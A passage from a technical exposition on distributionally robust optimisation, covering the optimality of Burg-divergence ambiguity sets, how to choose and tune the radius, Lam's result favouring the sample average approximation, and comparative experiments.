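The method-of-types count gives the upper bound on this probability, because powers of N do not affect an exponential rate. For the lower bound, any frequency vector q that a sample of size N can produce has probability at least (N + 1)^(−m) e^(−N·D(q‖p)). The nearest point must then be in the interior of the set or a limit of interior points, so that sample frequencies can fall close to it.

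Suppose the true distribution is (0.54, 0.30, 0.16), under which A has a mean cost of 11. The nearest sample frequencies that give A a mean cost of 8 or less are very close to (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), at a divergence of 0.0162. The probability of a sample mean that low therefore falls like e^(−0.0162N). The theorem gives only the rate of decay. For N = 100, the exponential is 20 per cent, while the actual probability is about 4 per cent.

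### The two halves of the proof

The first half shows that W(x, q), the worst case over the Burg ball around q, meets the requirement. As with a confidence set, there is no disappointment if the ball contains the true distribution p. Disappointment can therefore occur only if D(q‖p) > ρ, and by Sanov's theorem the probability of that event falls at least as fast as e^(−ρN).

The second half shows that no continuous predictor can be lower than W anywhere. Suppose that V(x, q′) < W(x, q′) for some decision x and some frequencies q′. The proof constructs a true distribution under which V fails:

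1. Take the distribution in the Burg ball around q′ that gives x its worst-case cost.
2. Move it slightly towards q′. Because the divergence is convex, it is now strictly inside the ball.
3. Mix in a little of the uniform distribution, so that every scenario has positive probability.

If both changes are small enough, the result is a distribution p with D(q′‖p) = ρ′ < ρ, and the expected cost of x under p is still above V(x, q′). Since V is continuous, this cost is also above V(x, q) for all q close to q′. If p is the true distribution, every sample with frequencies close to q′ therefore leads to disappointment. By Sanov's theorem, the probability of such a sample falls no faster than e^(−ρ′N), which is too slow for V to meet the requirement.

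This argument would fail without continuity. A predictor could then be lower only at irrational frequencies, which no finite sample can produce, so its probability of underestimation would not rise.

The KL ball illustrates the second half. At q = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and ρ = 0.02996, it predicts a cost of 11.90 for A, while the Burg ball predicts 12.25. Under the distribution p = (0.526, 0.293, 0.181), A has an expected cost of 12, and the divergence D(q‖p) is only 0.0270. If p is the true distribution, samples with frequencies near q make the KL ball underestimate A's cost, and their probability falls like e^(−0.0270N). At 1,000 observations, this exponential is about 20 times as large as e^(−0.02996N).

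Any predictor at or above W also meets the requirement, so many methods are safe but too cautious. By Pinsker's inequality, the variation ball of radius √(2ρ) contains the Burg ball of radius ρ, and it gives a prediction of 14.12 for A. A constant margin added to the sample mean would have to be about 6.1, the largest margin that the Burg ball adds for A across all possible frequencies, and would also give a prediction of about 14.1.

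### The chosen decision

Both halves extend to the decision that minimises the predicted cost. In the first half, the condition D(q‖p) > ρ does not depend on x, so the optimizer's curse does not lower the rate.

The second half compares the lowest predicted costs of two methods. Suppose that, at the frequencies q′, a rival method selects x′ and predicts a cost below the minimum of W(x, q′) over all decisions x. The Burg worst case of x′, W(x′, q′), is at least that minimum, so the rival's prediction for x′ is below W(x′, q′), and the earlier construction applies to x′.

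The chosen decision can jump, as in the running example, where it switches from A to B when A's predicted cost passes 11. If a rival's choice jumped at q′, samples close to q′ could lead to a different decision, and the argument would fail. Van Parys and colleagues therefore require a weak form of continuity, under which every neighbourhood of q′ contains frequencies where the choice does not jump. The proof replaces q′ with one of these frequencies.

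### Why the Burg ball and not the KL ball

The order of the arguments comes from Sanov's theorem, in which D(q‖p) measures how unlikely the frequencies q are in a sample drawn from p. The Burg ball contains every p for which q is not too unlikely. The reverse divergence D(p‖q) would apply to samples drawn from q, but here q is the observed frequencies.

No radius is large enough for the KL ball to guarantee an exponential rate. Suppose the first scenario has probability 0.99 and the third 0.01, so that A costs 0.5. All N observations fall in the first scenario with probability 0.99^N, or about e^(−0.01N), and a KL ball of any radius then contains only the empirical distribution and predicts a cost of zero. The rate approaches zero as the third scenario's probability does, so no exponential rate holds for every distribution. The Burg ball fails in the same way if it is restricted to observed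 scenarios. The full Burg ball with ρ = 0.02996 predicts 1.48 in such a sample, because it allows the unobserved third scenario a probability of up to 0.0295.

Van Parys and colleagues include the likelihood set of Wang, Glynn and Ye among earlier sets that use the KL order. The likelihood set is the Burg ball, so the optimal method was in use before anyone proved it optimal.

Bertsimas, Gupta and Kallus proposed taking the worst case over all distributions that a hypothesis test does not reject. With the likelihood-ratio test, this set is again the Burg ball. Zeitouni, Ziv and Merhav had proved in 1992 that this test is optimal in a similar sense. Among all tests whose chance of rejecting p when it is true falls at rate ρ or faster, it has the fastest-falling chance of accepting p when the data come from another distribution, whatever that distribution is.

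### What the guarantee is worth at a given sample size

Since disappointment requires D(q‖p) > ρ, the method-of-types bound on that event gives a guarantee at every N:

Pr(disappointment) ≤ (N + 1)^m e^(−ρN).

The bound holds for any fixed decision and for the chosen one, and it is the same as the bound for coverage of the true distribution. This is because the number of scenarios affects only the power of N. In terms of exponential rates, protecting every possible cost function therefore requires no larger a set than protecting one, although it can require a much larger set at a fixed sample size.

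For the running example with ρ = 0.02996, the bound is 101³ × 0.05, or about 51,500, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. With three scenarios and this radius, the bound first drops below 1 at about 650 observations and reaches 5 per cent at about 765. The rate alone would give 5 per cent at log(20)/ρ = 100 observations.

With N = 100, the bound is uninformative for any radius below 0.138. Reducing it to 5 per cent requires ρ = 0.168, which gives a prediction for A of about 19.8, compared with a sample mean of 8. This prediction is extremely safe if the true distribution is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), because it underestimates A only if the third scenario never occurs and the second occurs at most twice, which has a probability of about 10^(−19). The sharper concentration bounds allow a smaller radius but do not change the exponent, so the optimality result still holds.

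With m = 100 scenarios and N = 1,000 observations, the bound is uninformative for any radius below 0.69. An asymptotic argument that ignores powers of N is unreliable when m is not small compared with N.

### The cost of a fixed radius

A radius chosen as a rate does not shrink as the sample grows. If the true distribution is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and ρ stays at 0.02996, the predicted cost of A converges to 12.25, although A costs 8. A's worst-case cost is above 11 for any ρ above 0.0162, so a decision maker with a larger fixed radius eventually always chooses B and pays 3 more than necessary each time.

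This bias comes from requiring disappointment to fall exponentially, not from the Burg ball in particular. Sutter, Van Parys and Kuhn (2020), in *A General Framework for Optimal Data-Driven Optimization*, point out that any predictor meeting this requirement must settle above the true cost, and that the bias grows with the required rate. At ρ = 0.02996, the exponential e^(−ρN) is 5 per cent for 100 observations, but it falls to about 10^(−13) for 1,000 and about 10^(−130) for 10,000, and hardly anyone needs values that small.

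In the preprint of *From Data to Decisions*, Van Parys and colleagues examine how the margin depends on the data and conclude that some data sets are more valuable than others of the same size. For small ρ the margin is roughly √(2ρ) standard deviations of the cost, so equal increases in ρ raise the prediction by less each time. Their example has three scenarios, with a cost of 1 in the first and 0 in the others, and ρ = 0.05. The margin is 0.16 if the three scenarios are equally frequent, 0.10 if the first has a frequency of 1/18, and zero if only the first occurs, since the average cost is then already at its maximum. If the first scenario never occurs, the margin is 0.049, but the standard-deviation formula gives zero because it doesn't account for unobserved scenarios.

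Another reservation is that the theorem optimises the reported cost, while the decision maker wants the decision with the lowest true cost. Van Parys and colleagues say that no method can minimise the true cost directly, because it depends on the unknown p, so they minimise the reported cost subject to the requirement that it rarely falls below the true cost. A low and reliable report can still come with a poor decision, as the permanent choice of B shows. Bennouna and Van Parys (2021), in *Learning and Decision-Making with Data*, cite a 2021 result by Lam that favours the sample average approximation when methods are judged by how far the true cost of their decisions exceeds the optimum. In large samples and under mild conditions, the average of any convex increasing function of this excess is at least as small for the sample average approximation as for any other data-driven method.

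Disappointment also counts all underestimates equally, so the underestimate of 0.5 in the example where the KL ball fails counts as much as one of 50. A decision maker who can tolerate small overruns has less reason to insist on the rate, and so less reason to reject the KL ball on these grounds.

### Restricted models, continuous outcomes and dependent data

The requirement covers every distribution on the m scenarios, including ones the decision maker knows are impossible. The theorem of Sutter and colleagues allows a smaller family of models known to contain the true one. The optimal prediction is then the worst case over the models in that family that lie within the radius. For instance, if the decision maker knows that the third scenario's probability is at most 0.15, the optimal prediction for A at ρ = 0.02996 falls from 12.25 to 11.19.

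The first proof also assumes a finite list of scenarios. The published version extends it to any closed and bounded set of outcomes, with a cost that is continuous in the decision and the outcome. Van Parys and colleagues prove that the Burg worst case is still the unique best predictor for fixed decisions. For the chosen decision, the requirement holds if the predicted cost is raised by any positive amount, but whether it holds without the increase is an open question. The bound for a given N has no counterpart in this setting because its factor (N + 1)^m grows without limit as m does.

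Independence is the assumption that fails most often in practice, because demand, prices and weather tend to persist. Sutter and colleagues replace Sanov's theorem with a general large deviation principle. Suppose a statistic S summarises the data, and under model θ the probability that S is close to s falls like e^(−N·I(s, θ)), where I is called the rate function. Under regularity conditions, the best predictor that uses only S is the worst-case cost over all models θ with I(S, θ) ≤ ρ. The proof has the same two halves, with I in place of the Burg divergence. The cost need not be convex in the decision.

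The predictors in this result depend on the data only through S, so a method that uses the raw data might do better. Sutter and colleagues rule this out if the models form an exponential family with S as its sufficient statistic, which means that the data carry no information about θ beyond S. Estimating first and optimising afterwards then loses nothing. For independent draws from m scenarios, S is the empirical distribution and I is the Burg divergence. In this case the result also extends the original theorem by allowing the competing predictors to change with N, as long as they converge.

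For a Markov chain, where the next outcome depends only on the current one, the statistic S is the table of frequencies of consecutive pairs. For each state, the rate function computes the divergence between the observed transition probabilities and the model's, with the observed probabilities as the first argument. It then averages these divergences, weighting each state by how often it occurs. The shape of the ambiguity set therefore depends on how the process generates data as well as on the distribution of a single outcome.

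Persistence in the data widens the optimal margin. Suppose each observation repeats the previous one with probability one half and is otherwise a fresh draw, which roughly triples the variance of A's sample mean, as in the earlier example of correlated costs. To first order in √ρ, the optimal margin is then √3 times as wide, and the prediction for A at ρ = 0.02996 rises from about 11.6 to about 14.2. If a decision maker used the ball for independent data instead, underestimation would become rare more slowly than intended.

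Sutter and colleagues illustrate the independent case with a newsvendor who buys papers at 5 and sells them at 7. Demand is one plus a binomial variable with ten trials and success probability one half. They compare several predictors on 10,000 simulated data sets:

- the sample average, with and without a constant penalty;
- the worst case over distributions whose first four moments are close to those of the sample;
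- the worst case over a Wasserstein ball, which limits how far probability has to move to turn q into p;
- the worst case over the Burg ball.

The frequency of disappointment falls almost linearly on a logarithmic scale as the sample grows, except for the plain sample average, where it does not approach zero. For any given rate, the Burg ball has the lowest predicted cost in large samples, followed by the Wasserstein ball and then the moment set. The theorem already implies that the Burg ball has the lowest predicted cost in the limit, so the useful finding is that the exponential pattern appears at moderate sample sizes. The experiment covers only one demand distribution and does not show how large the Burg ball's advantage would be for others.

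### Weaker and stronger requirements

If the exponential requirement is too strict, it can be relaxed. Bennouna and Van Parys let the decision maker choose any sequence a_N and require that the probability of disappointment is at most about e^(−a_N), again for every decision and every true distribution. Predictors may now depend on N as well as on q. One predictor is at least as good as another if, in the limit, its margin over the mean cost is no larger at any q with all frequencies positive. The optimal method depends on how a_N compares with N.

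If a_N grows faster than N, the optimal method is classical robust optimisation, which predicts the highest cost across all scenarios. If every scenario has a probability of at least δ, then every sequence of N observations has a probability of at least δ^N, which falls only exponentially, so no sample is rare enough to ignore. A predictor that stayed below the highest cost at some frequencies would therefore underestimate the expected cost too often under a true distribution that puts nearly all its weight on the highest-cost scenario.

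If a_N = ρN, the Burg ball of radius ρ is optimal, as before. If a_N grows more slowly than N but still without limit, the optimal prediction is

c̄ + √(2a_N/N) · σ,

the sample mean plus a penalty proportional to the sample standard deviation. The penalty is the leading margin of the Burg ball at a radius of a_N/N. The other smooth divergences share it at suitably scaled radii, so they tie with the Burg ball in this comparison. The case for the Burg ball over the KL ball therefore rests on requirements that are at least exponential. A decision maker with a weaker requirement can choose a divergence on other grounds, such as computation.

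The table gives the optimal prediction for decision A under four requirements, if the sample frequencies stay at (0.6, 0.3, 0.1).

| Required bound on disappointment | Optimal method | N = 100 | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster than exponential | Highest cost | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| e^(−0.02996N) | Burg ball | 12.25 | 12.25 | 12.25 |
| e^(−0.3√N) | Variance penalty | 11.60 | 10.02 | 9.14 |
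| 1/N | Variance penalty | 12.46 | 9.73 | 8.63 |

Under the last two requirements, the prediction converges to the true cost, and the decision maker switches from B to A as data accumulate. Giving up the exponential rate is therefore enough to remove the permanent bias. The requirement e^(−0.3√N) is still strict, allowing a disappointment probability of only about 10^(−13) at 10,000 observations.

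The variance penalty also has a guarantee at finite N. Bennouna and Van Parys quote a 2009 bound by Maurer and Pontil. For a fixed decision and any a > 0, the true cost exceeds c̄ + √(2a/N) · σ + Ca/N with probability at most 2e^(−a), where C is a constant. Unlike the method-of-types bound, this bound has no factor that grows with the number of scenarios.

A constant probability of disappointment, such as 5 per cent, lies outside all three regimes because a_N then does not grow. Setting a_N = log 20 in the variance formula gives a margin of 2.45 standard errors, whereas 1.645 are enough in large samples. The theory is based on logarithms of probabilities and omits the factor in the probability that accounts for this difference. The theory therefore cannot replace the one-degree-of-freedom rule for a decision maker who wants exactly 5 per cent.

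A single data set also cannot show which regime a radius belongs to. With 100 observations, ρ = 0.02996 could be a fixed rate, 0.3/√N, or the chi-squared rule 2.996/N. All three give the same Burg ball and lead to B. At 1,000 observations with the same frequencies, the three radii are 0.030, 0.0095 and 0.0030, and only the fixed rate still leads to B.

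## Tuning the radius by out-of-sample performance

The rules so far set the radius from a chosen probability or rate, not from how the resulting decisions perform on new data. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, call the use of standard confidence levels "open loop", and see no reason to expect a level such as 95 per cent to produce good decisions. The alternative is to tune ρ like the penalty weight in a regression, by trying several values, scoring the decisions on data that were not used to produce them, and keeping the value with the best score.

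### Cross-validation

The usual procedure has five steps.

1. List some candidate radii, including zero, and divide the N observations at random into K groups, or folds, typically five or ten.
2. For each radius, leave out one fold and compute the robust decision from the other folds.
3. Score that decision by its ordinary average cost on the fold left out.
4. Repeat until each fold has been left out once, and average the K scores.
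5. Keep the radius with the lowest average, and solve the robust problem again on all N observations.

If the radius is meant to shrink like ρ₀/N, tuning ρ₀ makes more sense than tuning ρ. In five-fold cross-validation, each training set has 0.8N observations, so its radius should be 25% larger than the radius for the full sample.

In the running example, suppose the ten expensive outcomes are divided among five folds of 20 observations as 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and each fold contains six outcomes of the second scenario. The table shows the scores for the modified chi-squared ball.

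| Radius | Folds in which the training data lead to B | Average cost on the folds left out |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.012 | none | 8.0 |
| 0.012 to 0.024 | 1 | 9.6 |
| 0.024 to 0.042 | 2 | 10.7 |
| 0.042 to 0.068 | 3 | 11.3 |
| 0.068 to 0.105 | 4 | 11.4 |
| above 0.105 | all | 11.0 |

Cross-validation selects a radius below 0.012, at which the decision maker chooses A, as the sample average approximation does. Some intermediate radii score worse than always choosing B. This happens because a held-out fold with few expensive outcomes leaves more of them in the training data, so as the radius increases, the decision maker switches to B first in the folds where A would have been cheap.

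Random folds also give misleading scores when neighbouring observations resemble each other, because the training data contain near-copies of the data left out. In a regression of California house prices, Chen and colleagues used geographic blocks as folds. They tuned on the eastern half of the state and tested on the western fifth, but tuning can prepare a decision only for conditions that the folds contain. The model tuned this way with a conditional value-at-risk set had a mean absolute error of $130,000, compared with $127,000 for the sample average approximation. Its average error over the worst 2 per cent of cases was slightly lower, at $272,000 instead of $277,000.

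### The bootstrap

The bootstrap treats the sample as if it were the true distribution and generates new samples from it. Gotoh and colleagues use it as follows:

1. Draw N observations from the sample with replacement.
2. Compute the robust decision from this resample at every candidate radius.
3. Find the mean and variance of each decision's cost under the original frequencies q.
4. Repeat many times and average the means. For the variance, average the variances and add the variance of the means across resamples.

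A scenario that occurred once in the sample is missing from about 37 per cent of the resamples. The score therefore penalises decisions that do badly in scenarios missing from the resample. Poor performance in such scenarios is a weakness of the KL ball. Neither method can score decisions on an outcome missing from the whole sample.

A decision maker who looks only at the mean bootstrap score would also choose a small radius in the running example. The mean score is 8 plus three times the fraction of resamples that lead to B, and that fraction grows with the radius.

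### Tuning and certifying with the same data

Once the radius has been tuned on the data, the worst-case cost no longer has a known probability of bounding the true cost. If tuning selects a radius of zero, for example, the worst-case cost is just the sample mean of the cost. The best out-of-sample score isn't a safe substitute, because picking the best of several noisy estimates makes it too optimistic on average (the optimiser's curse).

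One remedy is to keep some observations out of both the optimisation and the tuning, and use them only to estimate the cost of the final decision. This gives a valid bound in large samples but leaves fewer data for each task. If the decision maker sets aside 30 of the 100 observations, the one-sided 95 per cent margin for A is about 4.4, compared with 2.4 for a decision fixed in advance and evaluated on all 100.

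Another remedy uses two radii. The bound from the rule with m − 1 degrees of freedom covers every decision, including a tuned one, so the decision maker can choose A with a small tuned radius and then report 11.90, A's worst case over the larger KL ball.

Learned radii have a similar problem. In *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Guo (2026) trained a network to adapt the radius of a Wasserstein ball to market conditions. The learned radius covered only 76 per cent of forecast errors in the test period, against a target of 90 per cent. Guo attributes the shortfall to prioritising performance and small radii, but coverage was only 75 per cent even without fine-tuning for decisions. Such a network could also set the radius of a phi-divergence ball, since the dual formulas accept any ρ, but its coverage would need a separate check.

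### A small loss in the mean for a large fall in variance

Gotoh and colleagues argue that tuning on the mean alone misses the main benefit of robustness. They study the penalised problem, in which the divergence is multiplied by 1/δ, so their δ is 1/λ in the earlier notation. A larger δ means more robustness, and δ = 0 gives the sample average approximation.

Their argument is easiest to follow with one decision variable x. Let x₀ minimise the true expected cost, let H be the second derivative of the expected cost at x₀, and let C be the covariance there between the cost and its derivative with respect to x. For small δ, the robust objective is approximately the mean plus δ/(2φ''(1)) times the variance. Minimising it moves the decision by about −δC/(φ''(1)H), which has two effects:

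- the mean cost rises by about δ²C²/(2φ''(1)²H);
- the variance of the cost falls by about 2δC²/(φ''(1)H).

The mean is flat at its minimum, so it changes only to second order in δ. The variance usually has a nonzero slope there, so it changes to first order. For a fixed radius ρ, the equivalent δ is about √(2φ''(1)ρ)/σ, so the mean rises in proportion to ρ and the variance falls in proportion to √ρ.

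In the running example, suppose the decision maker can put a share a of the activity into A and the rest into B, at an added cost of 2a². If (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) is the true distribution, the expected cost is 11 − 3a + 2a², which is lowest at a = 0.75. The robust share for the modified chi-squared ball around that distribution is (3 − 14.70√ρ)/4.

| ρ | Share in A | Expected cost | Variance of the cost |
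|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 9.875 | 121.5 |
| 0.001 | 0.634 | 9.902 | 86.8 |
| 0.004 | 0.518 | 9.983 | 57.9 |

The first step raises the expected cost by 0.3 per cent and lowers the variance by 29 per cent. Quadrupling the radius quadruples the increase in expected cost but less than doubles the reduction in variance.

The result holds only if the cost is smooth and strictly convex in the decision and the optimum is in the interior of the feasible set. Without the extra cost of 2a², the best share is 1, at the edge of the range. The mean cost has a nonzero slope there, so moving away from A raises it to first order.

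In a finite sample, the mean cost has another term, of order δ/N, because robustness also changes how much the decision varies from one sample to the next. This term can be positive or negative. When it is negative, a small δ lowers the mean cost, but by at most order 1/N².

Gotoh and colleagues estimate the mean and variance by bootstrap at each δ, plot one against the other, and stop where reducing the variance further would worsen the mean substantially. No formula determines this point, so the decision maker has to judge how much worse a mean to accept for a given reduction in variance.

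### Experiments with the frontier

All three of Gotoh and colleagues' experiments maximise a reward, so a higher mean is better. The first is an inventory problem with simulated demand, which averages 10 in 70 per cent of periods and 100 in the rest. For samples of 10, 30 and 50 observations, they compared the bootstrap frontier with the frontier from freshly simulated data. After rescaling, the two frontiers were more similar in shape for larger samples. Only the shape matters for choosing δ, because rescaling either axis does not change where the trade-off worsens.

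The second experiment allocates money among 10 industry portfolios using 50 months of returns, from April 1968 to June 1972. The bootstrap mean of the investor's utility was highest at δ = 0, so tuning on the mean alone would have given no robustness. At δ = 3, the estimated variance was 42 per cent lower than at δ = 0, and the mean only 0.07 per cent lower. The paper recommends a δ between 2 and 5. In three later periods of 50 months each, the mean and the variance both fell as δ rose, as the theory predicts.

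They also found that KL balls with nominal 90, 95 and 99 per cent coverage of the true distribution correspond to δ values of 55, 58 and 63, at the very conservative end of the frontier. The criticism is fair for sets designed to contain the true distribution, but it applies less to some other confidence rules. With 50 distinct observations, such a set needs a KL radius of about 0.7, while the one-sided rule with one degree of freedom gives 0.027. Since δ grows roughly in proportion to √ρ, the smaller radius corresponds to a δ of perhaps 10 or less, much closer to the recommended range.

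The third experiment fits a logistic regression to 569 breast cancer cases. A little robustness improved the mean as well as the variance. At δ = 0.2, the bootstrap log-likelihood was 1.1 per cent better than for ordinary maximum likelihood, with 33 per cent less variance. At δ = 0.4, it was about the same as for maximum likelihood, with almost 40 per cent less variance. The averages come from only 25 resamples, so the 1.1 per cent gain may be partly noise, but the fall in variance is large enough to take seriously.

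### Why no radius beats the sample average in large samples

In *On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization*, Lam (2021) judges a decision by its optimality gap, the amount by which its true expected cost exceeds the lowest achievable. Lam proves that, for smooth problems with a fixed number of decision variables, no sequence of radii shrinking to zero improves the distribution of this gap to first order. The theorem covers balls built from any phi-divergence that is smooth at 1, as well as many other forms of regularisation.

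With one decision variable, the robust decision differs from x₀ by about Y/√N − b√ρ, where Y is a normal variable with mean zero and b is a constant. The gap is then approximately

(H/2) · (Y²/N + b²ρ − 2bY√(ρ/N)).

The first term is the gap of the sample average approximation. The second is a loss caused by the shift in the decision. The third is as likely to be positive as negative for any given size of Y, so it adds noise without changing the average. If ρ shrinks faster than 1/N, the last two terms become negligible and the methods tie. If ρ shrinks more slowly, the second term dominates and the robust decision is worse by a growing factor. At the rate 1/N, all three terms matter and the robust decision has a larger and noisier gap. (Lam's formula for the shift in the decision lacks a factor of √2, which does not affect the theorem.)

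The radii from the confidence rules shrink like 1/N, so they fall into this last case. If ρ = φ''(1)χ²/(2N), the average gap grows by a factor of 1 + χ²r², where r is the correlation between the cost and its derivative at x₀. In the example with the extra cost of 2a², r = 1, so the one-sided rule with one degree of freedom multiplies the average gap by 3.7, and the rule with m − 1 degrees of freedom by 7.

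With 2,500 observations, the one-sided rule raises the average gap from 0.011 to 0.040 but lowers the variance of the cost by about 30 per cent. Both theorems are therefore correct about the same decision, and the disagreement is about what to value. Lam argues that any aversion to risk belongs in the cost function from the start. If the decision maker uses the decision many times, the variance of the average cost is also much smaller than the variance of a single cost.

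The theorem treats the radius as a fixed sequence, so it does not strictly apply to a radius that cross-validation picks from the data. However, a classical result, the local asymptotic minimax theorem, supports its conclusion. It limits the accuracy of any estimator that behaves stably under small changes in the true distribution, and the sample average approximation reaches that limit. Tuning might still lower the average gap through small terms that these theorems ignore. Lam shows that a penalty of order 1/N can achieve a gain of order 1/N², but the penalty also adds noise of order N^(−3/2), which is larger.

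### What the result leaves open

The neglected terms may matter in small samples. Bennouna and Van Parys accept Lam's result but still describe the sample average approximation as very prone to overfitting when data are limited. Lam points to inventory problems where demand follows a known parametric family and other methods provably do better at every sample size. The theorem does not apply when the number of decision variables is large compared with N.

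It also excludes problems in which the decision jumps. In some of these, the gap of the sample average approximation shrinks only at the rate 1/√N, and Lam cites work by Duchi and Namkoong in which a chi-squared ball improves the rate to 1/N. The choice between A and B shows where such a gain can come from. Suppose N = 100 and the first and third scenarios have probabilities 0.52 and 0.18, so that A's true expected cost is 12. The sample average approximation wrongly picks A in about 29 per cent of samples, so its average gap is 0.29. With the one-sided radius, the modified chi-squared ball picks A in only about 2 per cent of samples. But if the probabilities are 0.56 and 0.14, A's true expected cost is 10, and the average gap is about 0.26 for the sample average approximation and 0.8 for the robust choice. Using the ball shifts the choice towards the option with the certain cost, which reduces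 the average gap only when that option is better.

A decision maker who dislikes costs that vary has a reason to use a positive radius even if it raises the mean cost. Expressing the radius in more familiar terms may help. *Understanding Distributional Ambiguity via Non-robust Chance Constraint* (Ma, Leung and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a portfolio manager for whom a radius of 0.01 is equivalent to allowing at most a 2 per cent chance of a return below −13 per cent.

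Lam also accepts that some decision makers need a reliable upper estimate of the cost, which the sample average does not provide. They can get one without making a robust decision, by choosing the decision that minimises the sample average cost and then reporting its worst-case cost, at a radius valid for every decision.

### Recent comparisons

Chen and colleagues compared ambiguity sets in a newsvendor problem with five items, a holding cost of 3 and a shortage cost of 8. Training demand followed a heavy-tailed Student distribution with three degrees of freedom, and test demand included sudden surges in 0, 10 or 20 per cent of cases. They tested a KL ball around the empirical distribution, two Bayesian methods that use KL balls around fitted models, an outlier-robust Wasserstein set, and their own contamination set, which allows a fraction of the probability to move anywhere within a bounded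 region learned from the data.

They varied the KL radius up to 25 and scored each decision by half the sum of the mean and standard deviation of its cost on test data. When the test data included surges, the contamination set had the lowest (best) scores. Without surges, the best scores were similar across the leading methods, and a contamination set with a large tolerance was too cautious. One of the Bayesian methods gave the same results at radii of 5 and 10 because its KL ball had saturated. The contamination set took 1.3 seconds in total, the KL methods between 1.7 and 3.6 seconds, and the Wasserstein set 23.5 seconds. The contamination set was faster than the Bayesian methods partly because it used half as many simulated demands.

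This experiment compares the methods over ranges of radii on the test data, so it shows what each could achieve but not what a user would achieve by tuning. In another of their experiments, which classifies online comments as toxic or not, they tune the settings on validation data. The table gives average accuracy over 20 runs, overall and in the worst of 16 groups defined by the identities mentioned in the comment and the correct label.

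| Method | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sample average | 89.1% | 2.2% |
| Conditional value-at-risk | 83.5% | 23.0% |
| Chi-squared ball | 79.8% | 24.7% |
| Worst case over the groups | 77.0% | 45.6% |
| Worst case over the groups, with contamination | 82.8% | 51.6% |

The chi-squared ball greatly improved performance on the worst group but lowered overall accuracy by nine percentage points. Methods that used the group labels did about twice as well on the worst group. A phi-divergence ball can only increase the weight of comments with high losses, which are not necessarily from the worst group.

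In *On Over-Conservatism under Low-Probability Extreme Events*, Shen, Su and colleagues (2026) planned wind, solar and storage capacity using a weighted sum of the two kinds of distance, (1 − β) times the Wasserstein distance plus β times D(p‖q), with β = 0.97. They set the radius to the 95 per cent quantile of the distances between q and resamples drawn from it.

This bootstrap computes a confidence radius when no chi-squared table applies, and does not score any decisions. For a plain KL ball in the running example, it would return about 0.03, close to the radius from the rule with m − 1 degrees of freedom. It puts the resample first in the divergence, which keeps every distance finite. Putting the resample second, as the stand-in for the observed sample, would imitate coverage more closely, but the distance would be infinite whenever a resample missed a scenario.

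They tested the method on a small power network with ten years of weather and demand data, reserving the last part for testing. An extreme scenario with low wind and sun had a probability of 2.2 per cent in the training data. The worst-case distribution in the Wasserstein set raised that probability to 15.0 per cent, and the one in the combined set raised it to 7.5 per cent.

| Result on the reserved data | Wasserstein set | Combined set |
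|---|---|---|
| Cost on normal days (million yuan per day) | 0.1598 | 0.1462 |
| Energy not supplied on extreme days (MWh per day) | 166.43 | 165.24 |

The plan from the combined set used half as much storage, cost 8.5 per cent less on normal days and was about equally reliable on extreme ones. Shen and colleagues did not test plans from a plain KL ball or from the sample average approximation on the reserved data. The saving may therefore come simply from less caution about the extreme scenario, and a KL ball alone, which takes less computation to optimise, might have achieved it too.

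## Continuous outcomes, corrupted samples and changes in the distribution

In most of the results so far, ρ only has to allow for sampling error in the frequencies of a known list of scenarios. The role of ρ changes if the outcomes are continuous, if some of the records are wrong, or if the future distribution differs from the one that produced the data.

### Smoothing the divergence

A ball around a sample of a continuous quantity excludes the true distribution at every useful radius. The Burg worst case still bounds the cost of a decision fixed in advance. Van Parys and colleagues left open whether the same exponential rate holds for the decision that minimises the predicted cost, and Liu and colleagues proved that it does not. They constructed a continuous cost for which, at any ρ below log 2, the predicted cost of the chosen decision is too low with probability one.

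In a simple version of their construction, the outcome u is uniform between −1 and 1 and decision n costs sin(nu)/n, so every decision has a true expected cost of zero. In almost any sample, some n puts all N observations near the bottom of the sine wave, where the cost is about −1/n. Distributions in the Burg ball can place at most 1 − e^(−ρ) of the probability at the top of the wave, so the predicted cost of that decision is about (1 − 2e^(−ρ))/n, which is negative for ρ below log 2. The decision maker then picks a decision with a negative predicted cost and is always disappointed, because the true expected cost is zero.

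However, the disappointment is usually tiny. With 100 observations and ρ = 0.02996, roughly one wave in 140 has a negative predicted cost. With 1,000 observations, about one in 10^14 does, and a wave that fast has costs of about 10^(−14). This is why raising the prediction by any positive amount restores the rate, as Van Parys and colleagues had already shown.

Liu and colleagues repair the guarantee by smoothing the divergence. Before comparing the sample with a candidate p, they allow a small adjustment of the sample:

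D^ε(q, p) = min over q′ within ε of q of D(q′‖p).

The new ambiguity set contains every p with D^ε(q, p) ≤ ρ, so it is the union of the Burg balls around all the adjusted samples q′. A continuous p can now be in the set, because q′ can be continuous.

The distance between q and q′ can be the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. It can also be the Lévy–Prokhorov distance, which is at most ε if all but a fraction ε of the probability has to move no further than ε. For the second choice, the probability that any decision costs more than predicted is at most

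(8/ε)^C · e^(−ρN),

where C is the number of balls of radius ε/2 needed to cover all possible outcomes. The outcomes must lie in a closed and bounded set. The bound holds at every N and does not depend on how complicated the cost functions are, and the factor in front does not grow with N.

That factor can still be enormous. If outcomes lie between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1, then C = 10, and keeping the failure probability below 5 per cent with 1,000 observations requires ρ = 0.047. But this ε also allows a tenth of the probability to move anywhere, and reducing it to 0.01 raises the required ρ to 0.67. In two dimensions, a grid of 225 discs covers the unit square at ε = 0.1, which gives ρ = 0.99.

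The smoothed set therefore has two parameters, and the theory does not determine the best ε. As ε falls to zero, the prediction falls to the Burg worst case, which is a lower bound for every predictor that meets the exponential requirement. If the Burg worst case itself fails the requirement, as with the waves, there is no best predictor, because a smaller ε always gives a valid prediction that is at least as low. Liu and colleagues warn that the prediction may be very sensitive to ε when the cost functions are complex.

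### Comparison with Wasserstein balls

A Wasserstein ball contains every distribution within a Wasserstein distance w of q. Unlike those in a KL ball, its distributions can put probability on outcomes that never occurred. Burg balls also allow this but, unlike Wasserstein balls, ignore how far those outcomes are from the observed ones. Kuhn and colleagues credit work on Wasserstein balls with extending distributionally robust optimisation from finite lists of scenarios to continuous outcomes.

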